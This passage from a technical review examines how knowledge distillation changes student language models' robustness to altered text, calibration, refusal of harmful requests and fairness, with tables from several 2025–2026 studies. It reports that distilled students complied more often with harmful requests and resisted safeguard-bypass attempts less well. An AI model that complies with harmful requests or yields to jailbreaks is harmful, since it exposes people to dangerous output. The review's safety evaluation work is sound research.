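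The student improved further with a larger transfer set. Stacey and Rei asked GPT-3 to write about 48,000 sentence pairs in the style of four MNLI genres, giving it only a short description of each. The student then learned to match BERT's probabilities for these pairs. This raised its accuracy on the two MNLI tests to 57.2% and 59.9%, closing 14% and 23% of the gap, even though the second test contained only genres that GPT-3 had not imitated. When the researchers instead trained the student, TinyBERT, on the labels GPT-3 had been asked to write the pairs for, its accuracy on the first test fell to 45.6%, well below the baseline, because GPT-3's labels were unreliable.

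Repeating the training examples that the student got wrong raised its score on SNLI-hard from 60.0% to 65.9%, closing 38% of the gap, but removed the distilled student's advantage on the first MNLI test. A student can thus become more robust to misleading surface cues without improving on unfamiliar kinds of text.

In another experiment, the teacher and student were the same size. Distilling BERT into another BERT raised accuracy on the first MNLI test from 75.0% to 75.5%, and using an ensemble of teachers with the generated sentences raised it to 76.5%. For DeBERTa, a stronger model, the same steps raised accuracy from 84.6% to 84.8% and then to 85.8%. These small gains show that distillation can improve robustness when the student is large enough to use what the teacher provides.

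### DeepSeek-R1's students on altered text

The largest reported loss occurred in a student no smaller than the model it was built from. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models, including students of the reasoning model R1. The student in the table below began as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so the original Llama model is the baseline. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The last column shows a different student of R1 with about the same number of parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen3.

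| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Its R1-distilled version | R1 (teacher) | R1-distilled Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences altered to mislead | 56.9 | 2.6 | 67.2 | 65.6 |
| Unfamiliar writing styles | 79.4 | 10.0 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Handling harmful requests | 96.6 | 73.4 | 97.4 | 88.8 |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | 55.4 | 43.9 | 51.8 | 59.4 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90.3 | 89.2 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
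| Fairness and bias | 65.7 | 59.3 | 61.6 | 61.1 |

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored only 7.9 on the altered sentences. Size cannot explain these results, because a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 52.2 on the same test.

Deniz and colleagues blame the way R1's students were distilled. The students trained on text R1 had written, with no later phase of on-policy distillation on their own answers. According to the paper, the ordinary loss on the teacher's text pushes the student's probability for each of the teacher's words towards 1. The student's probabilities become too sharp, so a small change to the input can change its answer. The on-policy phase would have corrected this, but it requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, and R1 and these students do not.

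Besides the scores, the researchers compared the original and distilled models' hidden states after the last word of 50 altered film-review sentences. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for the 14B Qwen. For Cogito, a family of students distilled from the same two base models by a different method, it was 0.83 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. Cogito's method also improved the Qwen model's robustness and only moderately reduced the Llama model's.

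The claim that distillation sharpens the student's probabilities rests on an argument about the loss function, and the comparison of hidden states does not test it. R1's students learn to begin with a long stretch of reasoning, so their hidden states just before answering would probably differ from the original model's regardless of their confidence. The argument also assumes that each context has only one continuation. When the training text continues similar contexts in several ways, the ordinary loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Pretraining uses the same loss without making models this fragile.

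Flipped answers are also unlikely to explain scores this low. A model that guessed whether a review was positive or negative would be right about half the time, yet the Llama student scored 10.0 on reviews rewritten in unfamiliar styles. Many of its answers may have been in a form the scoring did not accept, or it may have reached the 2,048-token limit before finishing its reasoning. In either case, its judgement of the reviews may have changed much less than the scores suggest. The Qwen3 student also learned from R1 and scored 65.6, close to the teacher's 67.2, so training on R1's text does not always have this effect. Training one student with and without the on-policy phase, and measuring how concentrated its probabilities become, would test the proposed mechanism directly.

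### Confidence

MetaCompress includes a check called calibration alignment, which groups inputs by the teacher's confidence and compares the teacher's and student's accuracy within each group. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.06 in clone detection and 0.14 in vulnerability prediction. But the check doesn't compare the student's confidence with its accuracy, so a student could pass despite being badly overconfident or having copied a badly calibrated teacher.

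A model can use distillation to improve its own calibration. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, so it does little to train a reasoning model to report its uncertainty accurately. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes such a model stating 90% confidence in a wrong answer to a factual question. However, a simple classifier reading the model's hidden state at the end of its answer gave well-calibrated estimates, so the model already contained information about how likely it was to be right that its stated confidence did not reflect.

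The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model to state the confidence that the classifier had estimated. For Qwen3-14B, the expected calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones. The error after fine-tuning was almost five times as large on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones. The lower error shows that a student can learn calibration if the training signal includes it. However, teacher and student were the same model, so the result does not show what happens to calibration when a large model teaches a small one.

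### Refusing harmful requests

Students can lose refusal behaviour even when their training text contains nothing harmful. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three teachers into smaller models already trained to refuse harmful requests. They used 15,000 ordinary instructions and weighted the ordinary loss and the distillation loss equally. They also trained another copy of each student on the same text without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with on two benchmarks, so lower is better.

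| Student (teacher) | Benchmark | Before training | Trained without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (Llama 3.1 8B) | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B (Gemma 2 9B) | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (Qwen2.5 7B) | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

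Budathoki and colleagues conclude that distillation erodes safety, but in half of these comparisons the student trained without a teacher was slightly worse than the distilled one. Using a teacher clearly reduced safety only on HarmBench, for the Llama and Gemma students. Most of the other losses in safety came from further training on text that contained no refusals, which is a risk of any fine-tuning. The paper also tests the models on two other sets of harmful requests, but those results are hard to compare because some figures for students trained without a teacher appear to be fractions, while the others are percentages.

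The format of the training text made a large difference. Chat models use special markers around each message, and the results above come from training with those markers. When the researchers removed them from the training text, the distilled Qwen student complied with 34.9% and 17.8% of harmful requests, almost the same as before training, and the Gemma student with 19.2% and 14.3%. These students also improved less at following ordinary instructions. Every model was tested with the markers, so training without them may have left the models' behaviour in conversation largely unchanged.

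The researchers then gave the markers to only the teacher or only the student. They conclude that the student's format matters most, but the large losses occurred only when both models saw the markers. The Gemma student complied with 51.4% of SORRY-Bench requests when both models saw the markers, 18.3% when only the student did and 16.9% when only the teacher did. The Llama student's HarmBench results are harder to explain, because the student complied with 39.8% of requests when both models saw the markers, 29.8% when neither did and 11% to 13% when only one did.

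Distilling a teacher's safe behaviour does not reliably make students safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training students on a teacher's safe answers in several languages made them less safe. It also describes concurrent experiments in which distilling from the teacher's probabilities degraded safety 50% more than distilling from its text.

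In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), student models learned to reason about safety rules from a range of teachers but remained less safe than those teachers. The gap was not strictly proportional to the teacher's ability. The paper attributes part of the gap to habits from the student's pretraining that fine-tuning had hidden but not removed. Generating several answers and discarding those that most resembled the original model's behaviour made the students safer on three benchmarks, with little loss of general usefulness.

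Results for R1's students also depend on the test. In the *aiXamine* table above, the Llama student handled harmful requests much worse than the model it was built on. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six R1 students with the models they were built on and found a smaller change. The students' accuracy in identifying risky Chinese content was 2.17% lower, but they gave fewer harmful answers. Each student was the same size as the model it was built on, so size doesn't explain either difference.

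### Fairness

Deniz and colleagues' fairness score combines four tests, which cover stereotypes in answers to questions about people, whether predictions of income and occupation vary with sex, race or age, the treatment of gender in written answers, and whether the model favours particular ideologies. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.7 and its R1-distilled version 59.3. R1 itself scored 61.6, below the original Llama, so the distilled model may have picked up some of R1's bias. Fine-tuning in general could also have lowered the score, and the comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include a copy of Llama trained on similar text from another source.

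Fairness scores also fell with model size within the Qwen3.5 family, whose members share their later training, from 63.8 at 9 billion parameters to 59.3 at 4 billion and 47.0 at 2 billion. The drop from 4 billion to 2 billion was about twice the 6.4 points that Llama lost when distilled from R1. A developer who replaces a large model with a small distilled one may therefore lose fairness from both the smaller size and the distillation.

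### Repairing a finished student

A developer who finds such losses may be unable to repeat the distillation, because companies often release a student without its transfer set. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, propose adjusting the finished model instead. They start with a small set of paired statements, one desirable and one not, such as the true claim that fortune cookies originated in San Francisco and the false claim that they originated in China. They then calculate a single change to the student's parameters that favours the desirable statements, while limiting changes that would strongly affect its predictions on 10,000 passages of other text, which stand in for the missing transfer set.

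The tests covered three students of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and three students of a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen. The scores below measure, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly a model prefers undesirable statements to desirable ones, so lower is better. "Ethics" covers everyday moral judgements, and "truthfulness" covers questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows results for the stand-in text that generally worked better in each family, and the largest rise in perplexity with either text.

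| Student | Ethics, before and after | Truthfulness, before and after | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 120M | −3.36, −3.60 | 6.55, 6.39 | 0.64% |
| GPT-2 340M | −3.57, −3.81 | 5.71, 5.62 | 1.56% |
| GPT-2 760M | −3.51, −3.81 | 6.29, 5.99 | 1.33% |
| Qwen 200M | −3.35, −3.61 | 5.57, 5.27 | 0.02% |
| Qwen 500M | −3.41, −3.64 | 5.41, 5.15 | 0.06% |
| Qwen 1.2B | −3.42, −3.71 | 5.25, 4.93 | 0.35% |

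Across all runs, ethics scores improved by 5.3% to 8.6% and truthfulness scores by 1.6% to 6.1%. These percentages depend on the starting score, so the largest GPT-2 student's gain of 0.30 on both measures is reported as 8.55% for ethics and 4.77% for truthfulness. The researchers tested each repaired model on statements held back from the repair, but these came from the same two collections, so it is unclear how well the improvement extends to other kinds of question. They checked for side effects only by measuring perplexity, and a small rise in perplexity does not rule out a larger loss of accuracy on particular tasks.

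Shubham and colleagues describe the repair as reversing losses caused by distillation, but they compare each student only with its own repaired version. Without the teachers' scores, the paper cannot show whether truthfulness or ethics fell, or by how much. It also lacks the same-size baselines needed to show that a small model trained in the ordinary way would have done better. The Qwen students are a particularly doubtful case because they come from the MiniPLM project, whose method uses the teacher only to select training text. The repair may still be useful, since it improved all six students and would work equally well on a small model that never had a teacher.
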